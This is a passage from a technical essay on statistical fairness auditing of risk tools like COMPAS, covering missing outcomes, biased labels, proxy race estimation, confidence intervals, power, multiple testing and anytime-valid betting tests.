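A modest assumption can narrow the range considerably. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) limits how much the average outcome can differ between selected and unselected people with the same recorded characteristics. If a model predicts that 25% of the rejected applicants would repay, and we think it could be wrong by up to ten percentage points, then between 90 and 210 of them would repay and the TPR is between 59% and 77%. The 60-person audit gave the same range.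 Auditing more people would narrow the audit's range, but more data of the same kind would not narrow the bounds that come from this assumption.

Liu and colleagues use bounds to construct, in some cases, an alternative algorithm that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. Without assumptions about whose outcomes are missing, however, their results cover demographic parity but not equalized odds. Equalized odds is harder because each rate's denominator also depends on the missing outcomes.

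### When the decision changes the outcome

A rejected applicant has no loan to repay, so whether they "would have repaid" is hypothetical. In other cases, there is still an outcome to record, but the decision changes it. A tutor may prevent a student from failing, and jail prevents most new offences while a person is held.

Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020) therefore define *counterfactual equalized odds* in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*. They replace Y with Y⁰, the outcome a person would have without the intervention, and require the flag to be independent of group given Y⁰. The counterfactual TPR is the share flagged among people who would re-offend if released, or who would fail without a tutor.

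Their main example is a school district that wants to predict who needs a tutor. In the minority group, 60% of the students who would fail without a tutor already get one, compared with 40% in the majority group. A new tool satisfies ordinary equalized odds, flagging 80% of the students who fail and 10% of those who pass in both groups. If tutoring saves half of the students who need it, the numbers work out like this:

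| Per 100 students who need a tutor | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Already have one | 60 | 40 |
| Pass because of the tutor | 30 | 20 |
| Fail | 70 | 80 |
| Flagged among those who pass (10%) | 3 | 2 |
| Flagged among those who fail (80%) | 56 | 64 |
| Counterfactual TPR | 59% | 66% |

The recorded data count students who succeeded because of their tutors as students who never needed one, and more of these students are in the minority group. The more effective the tutoring, the greater the distortion. If tutoring always worked, the counterfactual TPRs would be 38% for the minority group and 52% for the majority group. If a district then gave tutors only to flagged students, the share of minority students in need who get one would fall from 60% to 38%, even though the recorded data would show that equalized odds was satisfied.

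Estimating the counterfactual rates takes a model of each person's chance m of the bad outcome without the intervention. A student with m = 0.3 counts as 0.3 of a student who would fail and 0.7 of one who would pass:

counterfactual FPR = sum of (1 − m) over flagged people / sum of (1 − m) over everyone in the group

To protect against errors in the model, Mishler and colleagues correct m with the outcomes they can observe. For people without the intervention, they replace m with

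m + (Y − m) / (chance of no intervention)

and for everyone else they leave m unchanged. The chance of no intervention comes from a second model. The error this leaves depends on the product of the two models' errors, so a good model of one can make up for a mediocre model of the other. Statisticians call such an estimate *doubly robust*.

The method still needs three assumptions. One person's intervention must not affect another person's outcome, every kind of person must have some chance of no intervention, and among people with the same records the decision must be unrelated to Y⁰. For COMPAS, the third assumption is doubtful if judges react to things in the courtroom that aren't in the file. Counterfactual equalized odds is better suited than the ordinary version to tools that guide interventions, but estimating it requires more untestable assumptions.

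### Re-arrest is not re-offending

Recorded outcomes can also be wrong, since many offences never lead to an arrest. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that policing contributes little to the racial difference in arrests.

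Uneven policing can make a tool's false positive rates look different between groups when they are actually the same. Suppose a tool flags 70 of 100 re-offenders and 30 of 100 other people in each of two groups. Police catch every re-offender in one group but only half in the other, regardless of score. In the less policed group, the 50 re-offenders who escape arrest are recorded as Y = 0, and 35 of them were flagged. The recorded FPR is therefore 65 of 150 (43%), compared with 30% in the other group. The TPR is still 70% in both groups, because the tool flagged the same share of arrested re-offenders as of all re-offenders.

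Fogliato and colleagues calculate how much such errors could change the results for COMPAS. To simplify the mathematics, they assume that no arrest is mistaken and that the records for Black defendants are accurate. Some white defendants recorded as Y = 0 are "hidden recidivists", who re-offended but were not arrested. If these make up 12% of all white defendants, Black and white defendants re-offend at the same rate.

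In ProPublica's counts, 12% is about 294 people. Moving them from Y = 0 to Y = 1 leaves 1,194 white defendants who did not re-offend and raises the number who did to 1,260. The new rates depend on how many of the 294 had a flag:

| Hidden re-offenders with a flag | White FPR | White TPR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 40% |
| 35% | 21% | 48% |
| All | 5% | 63% |
| *Black defendants, as recorded* | *45%* | *72%* |

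White defendants have lower rates than Black defendants in every row. So even if the two groups re-offend equally often, COMPAS's errors are still unequal, which is evidence against the view that different base rates alone explain the gaps. The gaps may be larger than ProPublica reported. The FPR gap shrinks only if COMPAS flagged fewer than 23% of the hidden re-offenders, and the TPR gap shrinks only if it flagged more than 52%. The two gaps therefore cannot both shrink, and both grow if the share is between 23% and 52%.

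To eliminate the FPR gap, about 710 white defendants, or 29% of them, would have to be hidden re-offenders with low scores. The white TPR would then drop to 30%, more than doubling the TPR gap. These calculations don't account for arrests of innocent people, and the authors call their two simplifying assumptions implausible.

Northpointe's defence is more fragile. COMPAS passes a standard statistical test of calibration by race, but Fogliato and colleagues found that it would fail if as few as 20 white defendants with a score of 8 had re-offended without being arrested, or 30 spread over scores 6 to 8. Missed arrests can also make a calibrated tool look miscalibrated. A tool they built from Pennsylvania sentencing records seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders, but would be calibrated if the right 6.9% of white re-offenders had escaped arrest.

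Collecting more of the same data cannot show which of these cases is real. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that we cannot tell from observed outcomes alone whether a difference between groups is genuine or comes from biased labels. It suggests running planned experiments, comparing with other measures of the same outcome, or reviewing some of the records more closely. For re-offending, the other measure could be anonymous surveys, if people answer them honestly.

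### Guessing race from names and addresses

So far we have assumed that the auditor knows each person's group. American lenders generally may not collect race for car loans or credit cards, though they must for mortgages. Regulators and companies therefore often estimate it with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and places:

chance of a race, given surname and area ∝ (share of people with the surname who are of that race) × (share of that race who live in the area)

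Suppose 40% of the people with a surname are Black and 60% are white, and a neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. Multiplying 40% by 3 gives 1.2, and multiplying 60% by 1 gives 0.6, so a resident with that surname has a 1.2 in 1.8, or 67%, chance of being Black. The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each race, which is not quite true because relatives often live near each other. The US consumer finance regulator relied on BISG in a 2013 case against Ally Bank that ended in a $98 million settlement.

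In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) explain how such estimates can exaggerate a gap. In their example, a rich neighbourhood has 70 residents of group A and 30 of group B, and a poor neighbourhood has 30 and 70. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns everybody to their neighbourhood's larger group gets rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

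Weighting gives the correct gap here, 40 points, if each rich resident counts as 0.7 of a person in group A and 0.3 of a person in group B, and each poor resident the other way round. But weighting assumes that neighbours of different races have the same approval rate. If lenders favour one group within neighbourhoods, the weighted gap is wrong too. When race was estimated from location alone for about 17 million mortgage applications where it was already known, assigning each applicant to a single group overstated the gaps for Black and Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them.

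These are gaps in approval rates. Gaps in true positive rates are harder to estimate, because the auditor needs the racial make-up of the people in each area who would repay, and the census covers everyone who lives there.

Wrong group labels can also hide a gap. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) show in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that each estimated group mixes people from different true groups, which pulls the groups' results together. Suppose that among COMPAS defendants with no new arrest, 80% of those labelled Black are Black and 90% of those labelled white are white. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the scores, the measured FPRs would be 40.6% and 25.6%, shrinking the gap from 21 points to 15. In North Carolina insurance data, however, Xin and colleagues found that the errors varied with neighbourhood wealth and racial make-up, so the estimated gap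 could be too small or too large.

### What two separate files can tell us

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, consider two files that cannot be matched person by person. One has flags, outcomes and addresses, and the other has race and addresses. They prove that the gaps in TPR and FPR generally cannot be determined from these files, even with unlimited data, unless the address (or whatever else the files share) perfectly predicts either race or the flags and outcomes.

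Suppose 100 people in a neighbourhood would repay a loan, 50 of them are Black, and the lender approves 60 of the 100. The lender must have approved at least 10 of the Black residents, because there are only 50 others, and it could have approved all 50, so their TPR is between 20% and 100%. If 95 of the 100 were Black, the range would be only 58% to 63%. Kallus and colleagues combine these limits across all neighbourhoods to find the smallest range that must contain the true gap between groups.

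For mortgages, with county and income as the shared information, the ranges for gaps in approval were so wide that they always included zero. The ranges were more informative for an algorithm that recommended high or low doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,891 patients. With genetic data standing in for race, the range showed that the algorithm had a lower TPR for Asian patients than for the others, so it more often missed those who needed a high dose. But even with data on current medication added, the range did not show whether the TPR was higher for white or Black patients.

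Newer methods try to improve on bounds by adding an assumption. BIRDiE, which McCartan and colleagues published in 2025, uses surnames to correct the estimated gaps. As Xin and colleagues describe it, the method assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, location and other recorded characteristics. The assumption could fail if, for example, a lender's staff react to the names themselves.

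Companies already use inferred race. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes LinkedIn's system, which combines BISG with a voluntary survey that covers only about 6% of the company's American members. One team holds the race probabilities and another holds the scores and outcomes. They exchange only encrypted data, and the system decrypts just the totals. This protects members' privacy, but it cannot remove the ambiguity that Kallus and colleagues identified.

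LinkedIn had also tried to measure gaps from the survey alone, correcting for respondents having chosen to take part. The corrected estimates had the right direction, but the size of the gaps was hard to estimate accurately. Surveying a random sample of members would avoid that problem if most of them answered, just as the lender's random audit avoids having to guess who would have repaid.

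## How uncertain is an estimated gap?

Even if every outcome and group label is correct, an estimated gap depends partly on who happened to be screened. A tool with a true TPR of 70% will flag 14 of 20 re-offenders on average, but 12 or 16 would be no surprise. The methods below measure this random error for an auditor who looks once, at an amount of data fixed in advance. (Looking after every case requires wider intervals.)

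### The standard error of a gap

Take a group with n re-offenders, and suppose the tool flags each of them independently with probability p. Write 1 for each flagged person and 0 for each of the others. One person's value then has variance p(1 − p). Variances of independent people add up, so the number flagged has variance n × p(1 − p), and dividing that number by n to get a rate divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of the result:

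SE of a rate = √[p(1 − p) / n]

Two groups contain different people, so their errors are independent too, and the variances add again when we subtract one rate from the other:

SE of a gap = √[p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂]

With large counts the errors follow a normal curve, and the estimate lands within 1.96 standard errors of the true gap in about 95% of samples. The estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is therefore a 95% confidence interval. For ProPublica's counts, in percentage points:

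| | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 44.8 (SE 1.17, 1,795 people) | 72.0 (SE 1.03, 1,901 people) |
| White defendants | 23.5 (SE 1.10, 1,488 people) | 52.3 (SE 1.61, 966 people) |
| Gap | 21.4 (SE 1.61) | 19.7 (SE 1.91) |
| 95% interval for the gap | 18.2 to 24.5 | 16.0 to 23.5 |

Both gaps are more than ten standard errors from zero, so chance is very unlikely to explain either. Early estimates would have been much less certain. After roughly the first month, with 100 people without a new arrest in each group, the same FPR gap would have had an interval of 9 to 34 points.

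ProPublica obtained the scores of everyone the county had assessed, so nothing is random if we only want to know how COMPAS treated these 6,150 people. The interval is for the gap we should expect when COMPAS scores other defendants like them.

The formula also accounts only for random error. In the calculation by Fogliato and colleagues, missed arrests could put the white FPR anywhere from 5% to 29%, a far wider range than any interval in the table. The formula also ignores links between cases. If defendants arrested together tend to get similar scores, a hundred of them provide less information than a hundred unrelated defendants, and the true standard error is larger than the formula gives.

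### How many people an audit needs

The n in these formulas is the number of people in one group with one outcome. The 966 white re-offenders are only 16% of the people in the table but account for 71% of the variance of the TPR gap. Doubling their number would cut the standard error from 1.91 points to 1.53. Doubling the number of Black re-offenders would cut it only to 1.76, and adding people without a new arrest would not change it.

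To plan an audit, we need the chance that it will detect a gap of a given size, which statisticians call its *power*. Suppose the auditor reports a gap whenever the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the estimate falls short half the time, and the power is 50%. For 80% power the true gap has to be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, since 80% of a normal curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. Setting the gap g equal to 2.80 standard errors, with the same n in both groups, gives

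n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / g²

Because g is squared, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed:

| True TPRs | Gap | Re-offenders needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 20 points | 90 |
| 70% and 60% | 10 points | 350 |
| 70% and 65% | 5 points | 1,370 |
| 70% and 68% | 2 points | 8,400 |

These are people with Y = 1, who may be rare. If a group makes up a tenth of those screened and a tenth of its members have Y = 1, collecting the 1,370 cases in the third row takes about 137,000 screenings. Broward County screened fewer than 6,000 people a year, so that would have taken about 23 years.

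That figure is somewhat pessimistic, because by then the larger group would have over 12,000 cases with Y = 1 at the same base rate. Its estimated TPR would have almost no sampling error, so the smaller group's could be estimated less precisely. If the smaller group has the lower TPR, about 79,000 screenings would be enough for 80% power, which would still take 13 years at Broward's volume.

An audit with little statistical power will usually find no gap, even if one exists. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a company's audit of software that handles requests for insurers to approve treatment, reports power next to each comparison. Power was above 80% for sex, age and socioeconomic status but limited for race, which the company attributes to the small number of people in some racial groups "rather than evidence of parity".

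### When the number of re-offenders is itself random

The derivation above treats n as fixed, but the number of screened people who re-offend is random, so a TPR is one random count divided by another. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2020) derives the large-sample theory for this case using the *delta method*, which approximates a smooth function of several averages by a linear function near their true values.

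For each group, let r be the share of all N people screened who belong to it and have Y = 1, and let q be the share who also have a flag. The TPR is q / r. Both shares are averages over the same N people, so they are approximately normal in large samples, and their errors are correlated. The straight-line approximation turns the variances and the covariance of the two shares into a variance for their ratio. After cancellation, what remains is

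variance of the TPR = TPR × (1 − TPR) / (N × r)

Here N × r is the expected number of re-offenders in the group, so we get the simple formula back. The randomness of n makes no difference once samples are large.

Besse and colleagues prove their theorem for the ratio of two groups' TPRs rather than the difference. Applied to COMPAS, the theory gives a TPR ratio of 1.38 (interval about 1.29 to 1.47) and an FPR ratio of 1.91 (interval about 1.71 to 2.11). ProPublica's "nearly twice as likely" is therefore a safe description of the size of the effect. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* proves a general version that also covers differences in TPR.

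### Intervals for small counts

The Wald interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable when counts are small. If a tool flags all 10 re-offenders in a group, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though ten people are too few to establish that the true positive rate is exactly 100%.

Edwin Wilson's interval, from 1927, avoids the problem by considering every candidate for the true rate. For each candidate it computes the standard error from the candidate itself, and keeps the candidate if the observed rate p is within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving for the two end points gives, with z = 1.96,

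[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 10 flags out of 10, this gives 72% to 100%. Robert Newcombe's method for a gap combines the Wilson limits of the two groups, l₁ to u₁ and l₂ to u₂:

lower limit = (p₁ − p₂) − √[(p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²]

upper limit = (p₁ − p₂) + √[(u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²]

The *bootstrap* gives an interval without a formula. A computer draws a new sample of the same size from each group's records, with replacement, and recomputes the gap. It repeats this thousands of times, and the interval is the middle 95% of the results. A *Bayesian* interval combines a prior belief about each rate with the observed counts. This gives a probability distribution for the gap, and the interval covers its middle 95%.

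Suppose the tool flags 10 of 10 re-offenders in one group and 14 of 20 in another, a gap of 30 points:

| Method | 95% interval for the gap, in points |
|---|---|
| Wald | 10 to 50 |
| Bootstrap | 10 to 50 |
| Newcombe | −2 to 52 |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | −2 to 47 |

The Wald and bootstrap intervals exclude zero only because they treat the first group's rate as known exactly. The ten people used to estimate that rate were all flagged, so every bootstrap resample gives the same rate.

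In one comparison of rates of favourable decisions in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, the smallest subgroup had two members. The Wald and bootstrap intervals for its disparity both ran from −0.204 to −0.192, which is narrower than one might expect for a group of two thousand, while the Bayesian interval was more than fifty times as wide.

*Fairness Theatre* (2026), which evaluates an early warning system, provides a less extreme case. For 42 people of unknown gender, it reports a TPR of 67% (bootstrap interval 44% to 88%) and an FPR of 12.5% (0% to 27%). These rates imply that the system flagged 12 of the 18 people with Y = 1 and 3 of the 24 with Y = 0. The interval for the TPR is reasonable, since Wilson's interval would be 44% to 84%. But the interval for the FPR includes zero, and the true FPR can't be zero because the system has already flagged three people wrongly. Wilson's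 interval for the FPR is 4% to 31%.

Newcombe's method is a good default for plain counts, but it does not apply directly to weighted cases such as the audited loan applicants or the censored defendants in earlier sections. The bootstrap can handle weights if every cell of the table has enough people. With tens of thousands of records, it gives nearly the same interval as a formula. For a ratio of favourable-decision rates in American census data, Besse and colleagues got an interval of 0.349 to 0.384 from the delta method and 0.349 to 0.385 from 1,000 bootstrap resamples.

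Bayesian intervals work at any sample size, but with very few cases they mostly reflect the prior. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* uses them when any of the four counts in a comparison is below 30, and Wald intervals otherwise. On the census data, this rule found 1,097 violations across all subgroups and repeated splits of the data. Lowering the minimum count from 30 to 1 raised the number to 1,159, which the paper attributes to the Wald test rejecting too easily in tiny groups.

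### How often small audits mislead

Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, repeatedly drew random samples of 50, 100 and 200 people from each of four datasets and used their known outcomes to estimate the TPR gap between two groups. Many estimates were two or three times the gap in the full data, and a fairly large share had the wrong sign.

They also simulated a population in which the smaller group makes up 20%, both base rates are 20%, and the true TPRs are 95% and 90%. An auditor needed at least 96,000 people with known outcomes to have a 95% chance of estimating the five-point gap to within one point. The standard-error formula gives about 98,000 if the smaller group has the lower TPR, so ordinary sampling error explains the large sample size, and counting the same records differently would not reduce the number needed.

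The more recent paper *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* examines what happens when auditors ignore this error and apply one fixed limit to every group. It trained a model on ProPublica's data and audited it on 20 random splits. For one small subgroup, the difference in favourable predictions exceeded 10 points in about half of the splits, so an auditor's verdict would have depended on which split they used. The paper's test found no violation in any split. For a larger subgroup, the 10-point rule was equally inconsistent, but the test found a violation in every split.

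The same paper calculates the smallest group in which any result could count as evidence of a disadvantage. If a system refuses half of the population, refusing nine members of a group of ten is enough. If it refuses 90% of the population, the smallest such group has 35 members, and it provides evidence only if the system refused all 35. For a TPR, only the members with Y = 1 would count towards such a minimum.

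*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) tested its procedure on simulated data with a 15-point gap. The procedure confirmed the gap in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had 5 people and about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends calling a subgroup "unresolved" rather than fair when no gap is confirmed. If someone suspects harm in a group too small to test, it suggests looking at other evidence, such as the features the system uses and documented practice.

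Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, audited models for 16 simulated diseases across 15 characteristics, including race, income and housing. For each characteristic they computed a minimum detectable gap by turning the power formula round, using the number of people with Y = 1 in the smallest group:

| Characteristic | Largest gap | People with Y = 1 in the smallest group | Minimum detectable gap | Diseases with a significant gap |
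|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 27 points | 9 | 60 points | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 19 points | 123 | 16 points | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 11 points | 30 | 33 points | 0 of 16 |
| Disability | 10 points | 112 | 17 points | 16 of 16 |

The gap for race was larger than the gap for food security, but it was significant less often because one racial group had only about nine relevant patients. For 12 of the 15 characteristics, the observed gap was smaller than the minimum.

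This minimum is only a rough guide. For disability, a gap of 10 points was significant for every disease, although the minimum was 17. The formula assumes that both groups are as small as the smallest one, and a gap below the minimum can still be detected, but with less than an 80% chance. Even a rough minimum is enough to show that finding no significant gap by age is very little evidence that there is none.

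### Why the largest gap is too large

The largest estimated gap is the difference between the highest and lowest estimated group rates. Random error pushes some groups' rates up and others down, so this gap is too large on average, even if each group's estimated rate is unbiased.

Suppose six groups all have a TPR of 70%, and each has about 233 re-offenders, so that each estimate has a standard error of 0.03. The true gap is zero, but the expected range of six independent normal values is 2.53 standard errors, or 7.6 points. The bias grows with the number of groups:

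| Groups with identical true rates | Average largest gap | Exceeded in 5% of audits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 points | 8.3 points |
| 6 | 7.6 points | 12.1 points |
| 10 | 9.2 points | 13.4 points |
| 20 | 11.2 points | 15.0 points |

A monitor with a tolerance of 0.1 would usually flag a perfectly fair system with 20 such groups. The last column gives a simple remedy. If the largest gap among six groups of this size is 16 points, chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one audit in twenty.

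*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that the same upward bias affects all the common summaries of differences across many groups, including the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest and the average distance from the mean. Auditors who compare a tool's fairness by age and by language could conclude that language is the bigger problem only because there are more languages than age groups.

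They recommend measuring the variance of the rates across groups, because its bias is easy to calculate:

expected variance of the estimated rates = variance of the true rates + average squared standard error

Subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the estimated rates removes the bias. In the six-group example, the expected variance is 0.0009, which is 0.03 squared, so the subtraction leaves zero.

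The bootstrap needs a further correction. The original estimates already contain sampling error, and resampling adds a second helping of about the same size. Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people in 100 groups and checked how often 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance:

| | No correction | Corrected once | Corrected twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups truly equal | 0% | 0% | 99% to 99.7% |
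| Groups truly unequal | 10% to 15% | 60% to 68% | 93% to 95% |

For a model that predicted from American census data who earned more than $50,000, the uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in TPR by race and by age, but the twice-corrected intervals included zero. Unlike the largest gap, the variance does not identify the group that fares worst.

### Borrowing strength across groups

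Once we know how much the true rates vary, we can also improve the estimate for each group. *Partial pooling* moves every group's rate towards the overall average, and moves the uncertain ones furthest. If τ² is the corrected variance between groups, the weight on a group's own data is

τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Suppose six groups have estimated TPRs of 62%, 66%, 69%, 71%, 74% and 78%, each with a standard error of 0.03. The variance of these rates is 0.00324. Subtracting the squared standard error, 0.0009, leaves τ² = 0.00234, so the weight is 0.00234/0.00324 = 0.72. The lowest rate moves up to 64% and the highest down to 76%, and the largest gap shrinks from 16 points to about 12. This method uses the data to determine how far to shrink the rates, whereas smoothing adds a fixed number of imaginary cases.

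Partial pooling assumes that the groups resemble one another, which may be what is in dispute. Suppose a seventh group has ten re-offenders, giving a standard error of about 0.145 and a weight of 0.1 on the group's own rate. If the tool flagged only four of the ten, partial pooling would turn the 40% into 67%. That is a sensible guess if nothing sets the group apart, but it could also hide serious mistreatment, so an auditor should publish the raw counts beside the pooled rates.

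Ji and colleagues combine pooling with data on people whose outcomes are not yet known. They first use the known outcomes to estimate the chance of Y = 1 at each score, with a separate curve for each group but a shared prior that keeps the curves from being too far apart. Each person without an outcome then counts as a fraction of a person with Y = 1. A court would have many such people, since everyone still in the follow-up window has a score.

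For a small neural network trained on ProPublica's data, the TPR gap between men and women estimated from 200 known outcomes was off by 10 points on average. Adding people without known outcomes reduced the error to 1.9 points. The improvement was smaller for one model of the census data, where the error fell from 15 points to 11.5. The resulting intervals also tended to become too narrow as the number of known outcomes grew, probably because the curves had the wrong shape. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) describes later work by Gao and Gronsbell that develops formal inference from the same combination of data.

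### Testing many groups at once

An auditor who tests 48 groups at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms even if the system treats them all alike. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with two groups, because equalized odds compares two rates. To be 95% sure that both intervals contain the true gaps, we can make each a 97.5% interval by replacing 1.96 with 2.24. For COMPAS, the intervals are then 17.8 to 25.0 points for the FPR gap and 15.5 to 24.0 points for the TPR gap.

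This *Bonferroni* correction, which divides the permitted error equally among the comparisons, makes the margins of error wider than necessary when groups overlap. Black women under 25 also belong to the groups of Black defendants, women and people under 25, so the errors in these groups' rates tend to be correlated. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap to account for this overlap. In each resample, they measure how far each group's disparity deviates from its original estimate, scale the deviations so that tiny groups do not dominate, and record the largest. The 95th percentile of these maxima gives a margin of error that holds for all the groups at once.

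They suggest such strict bounds for certifying that a system performs adequately. They accept a weaker guarantee for flagging possible problems, one that limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported groups that should not be on the list. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the groups' p-values (how often chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme) from smallest to largest. With 48 groups and a limit of 10%, it compares the smallest with 0.1/48, the second with 0.2/48, and so on. It then reports every group up to the last one whose p-value is no larger than its threshold.

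Cherian and Candès applied this procedure to 6,781 defendants in the Broward data, looking for combinations of race, sex and age with an FPR more than five percentage points above the average. Among Black defendants it identified the younger ones, and it also identified nearly every other group under 25. A comparison by race alone would have missed this pattern. Many people would accept age, unlike race, as a reason for a higher score, but a young defendant who does not re-offend has the same complaint about being wrongly flagged.

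Their guarantees hold only in large samples. In simulations, bounds meant to hold 90% of the time held in 82% to 84% of trials with 100 records, and in 88% to 91% with 1,600 records.

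## How can the gap be checked after every case without false alarms?

The intervals in the last section are valid for a single check, made after a number of cases fixed in advance. A monitor recalculates the gap whenever a case closes. If an auditor runs an ordinary 5% test each time and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm will be far higher than 5%.

### What repeated looks do to a 5% test

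Cancer researchers met this problem because they review a trial every few months while patients are still joining. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the chance that at least one of several 5% tests finds a difference between two equally good treatments, and the stricter level that each test needs to keep the overall chance at 5%:

| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm with 5% tests | Level needed at each look |
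|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |
| 100 | 37% | |
| 1,000 | 53% | |

Ten looks at the accumulating data give a false alarm 19% of the time, compared with 40% for ten tests on separate data, because successive looks share most of their data. But the rate keeps rising with more looks, and with unlimited looks a false alarm is certain. As the number of cases t grows, the typical error of an estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, while its largest swings shrink slightly more slowly, in proportion to √(log log t / t). A swing therefore eventually exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or any other fixed multiple. Simulations cited in *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* agree with Pocock's table, with an error rate of up to 14.3% for five looks.

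Pocock illustrates the correction with a lymphoma trial that planned five looks at the data, each requiring a p-value below 1.58%. At the last look the p-value was between 1.58% and 5%, and Pocock calls one treatment's apparent advantage interesting but inconclusive. A county that reviewed its risk tool every quarter for five years could apply the same correction by testing at the 0.75% level in each of its 20 reviews. But the auditor has to choose the number of looks beforehand, so the method does not suit a monitor that checks after every case and has no end date.

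### Betting against the system

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, use a test that allows any number of looks. They imagine a sceptic who thinks the system is unfair and bets on its flags. She starts with a wealth of 1. To test the FPR on COMPAS, we take settled cases with no new arrest in pairs, one Black defendant and one white. Before seeing each pair's flags, the sceptic chooses a stake λ between −1 and 1. Her wealth is then multiplied by

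1 + λ × (Ŷ of the Black defendant − Ŷ of the white defendant)

With a stake of 0.5, the sceptic's wealth grows by half if COMPAS flagged only the Black defendant and falls by half if it flagged only the white one. It stays the same if COMPAS flagged both or neither. A negative stake is a bet on the opposite gap. The sceptic declares the system unfair when her wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a test at the 5% level.

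If the two FPRs are equal, the difference between the flags is zero on average. The stake is fixed before the pair arrives, so the average multiplier is 1 and no betting strategy can make an expected profit. A process like this, whose expected next value always equals its present value, is called a martingale. *Ville's inequality*, published by Jean Ville in 1939, limits the probability that a martingale that never goes negative will ever grow large.

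To prove this, suppose the sceptic stops betting as soon as she has at least 20 and keeps the money. Her expected wealth after n pairs is still 1, because neither a fair bet nor a skipped bet changes it. Let q be the probability that she reached 20 at some point during those n pairs. In those cases she has at least 20 now, and in all other cases she has at least 0, because a stake of at most 1 cannot lose more than she has. Her expected wealth is therefore at least 20q, and since it equals 1, q is at most 1/20. This is true for every n, so the chance that she *ever* reaches 20 is at most 5%. The same steps with 1/α in place of 20 give a chance of at most α.

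The guarantee holds however often the auditor looks and whenever they stop, which makes the test *anytime-valid*. It needs no large-sample approximation either.

### How fast the wealth grows

With COMPAS's FPRs of 44.85% and 23.45%, and pairs drawn at random, the tool flags only the Black defendant in 34.3% of pairs and only the white defendant in 12.9%. Because gains and losses multiply, we average their logarithms. With a stake of 0.5, the average growth per pair is

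0.343 × ln 1.5 + 0.129 × ln 0.5 = 0.0496

Since ln 20 is 3.00, wealth growing at this rate reaches 20 after about 60 pairs. About a hundred white defendants a month complete two years without an arrest, so collecting 60 pairs would take less than three weeks after the first outcomes are settled. By a rough normal approximation, more than a quarter of runs would reach 20 within 30 pairs, and more than one in ten would need over 120.

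The size of the stake matters:

| Stake | Average growth per pair | Pairs to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.019 | 157 |
| 0.25 | 0.039 | 76 |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 60 |
| 0.8 | −0.006 | wealth shrinks on average |

A sceptic who stakes too little wins slowly, and one who stakes too much loses money even though she is right about the system. The stake of 0.5 is close to the best one, 0.45, but we could choose it only because ProPublica had already published the rates. An auditor without those rates would not know the size of the gap, or even its direction.

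Chugg and colleagues therefore let the stake adapt, using a method called *Online Newton Step*. Write g for the difference between the flags in the latest pair (1, 0 or −1), and let z = g / (1 + λg). The next stake is

λ + 2.22 × z / (1 + sum of all z² so far)

with a limit of 0.5 in either direction. The stake moves towards whichever side has just won, in smaller and smaller steps as evidence accumulates. (The paper prints the rule with the sign of the old stake reversed, which would make the sceptic change sides after every tie.) Here are five invented pairs, with a fixed stake of 0.5 for comparison:

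| Pair | Flagged | Wealth, fixed stake | Adaptive stake | Wealth, adaptive stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black defendant only | 1.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Black defendant only | 2.25 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | Neither | 2.25 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | White defendant only | 1.13 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
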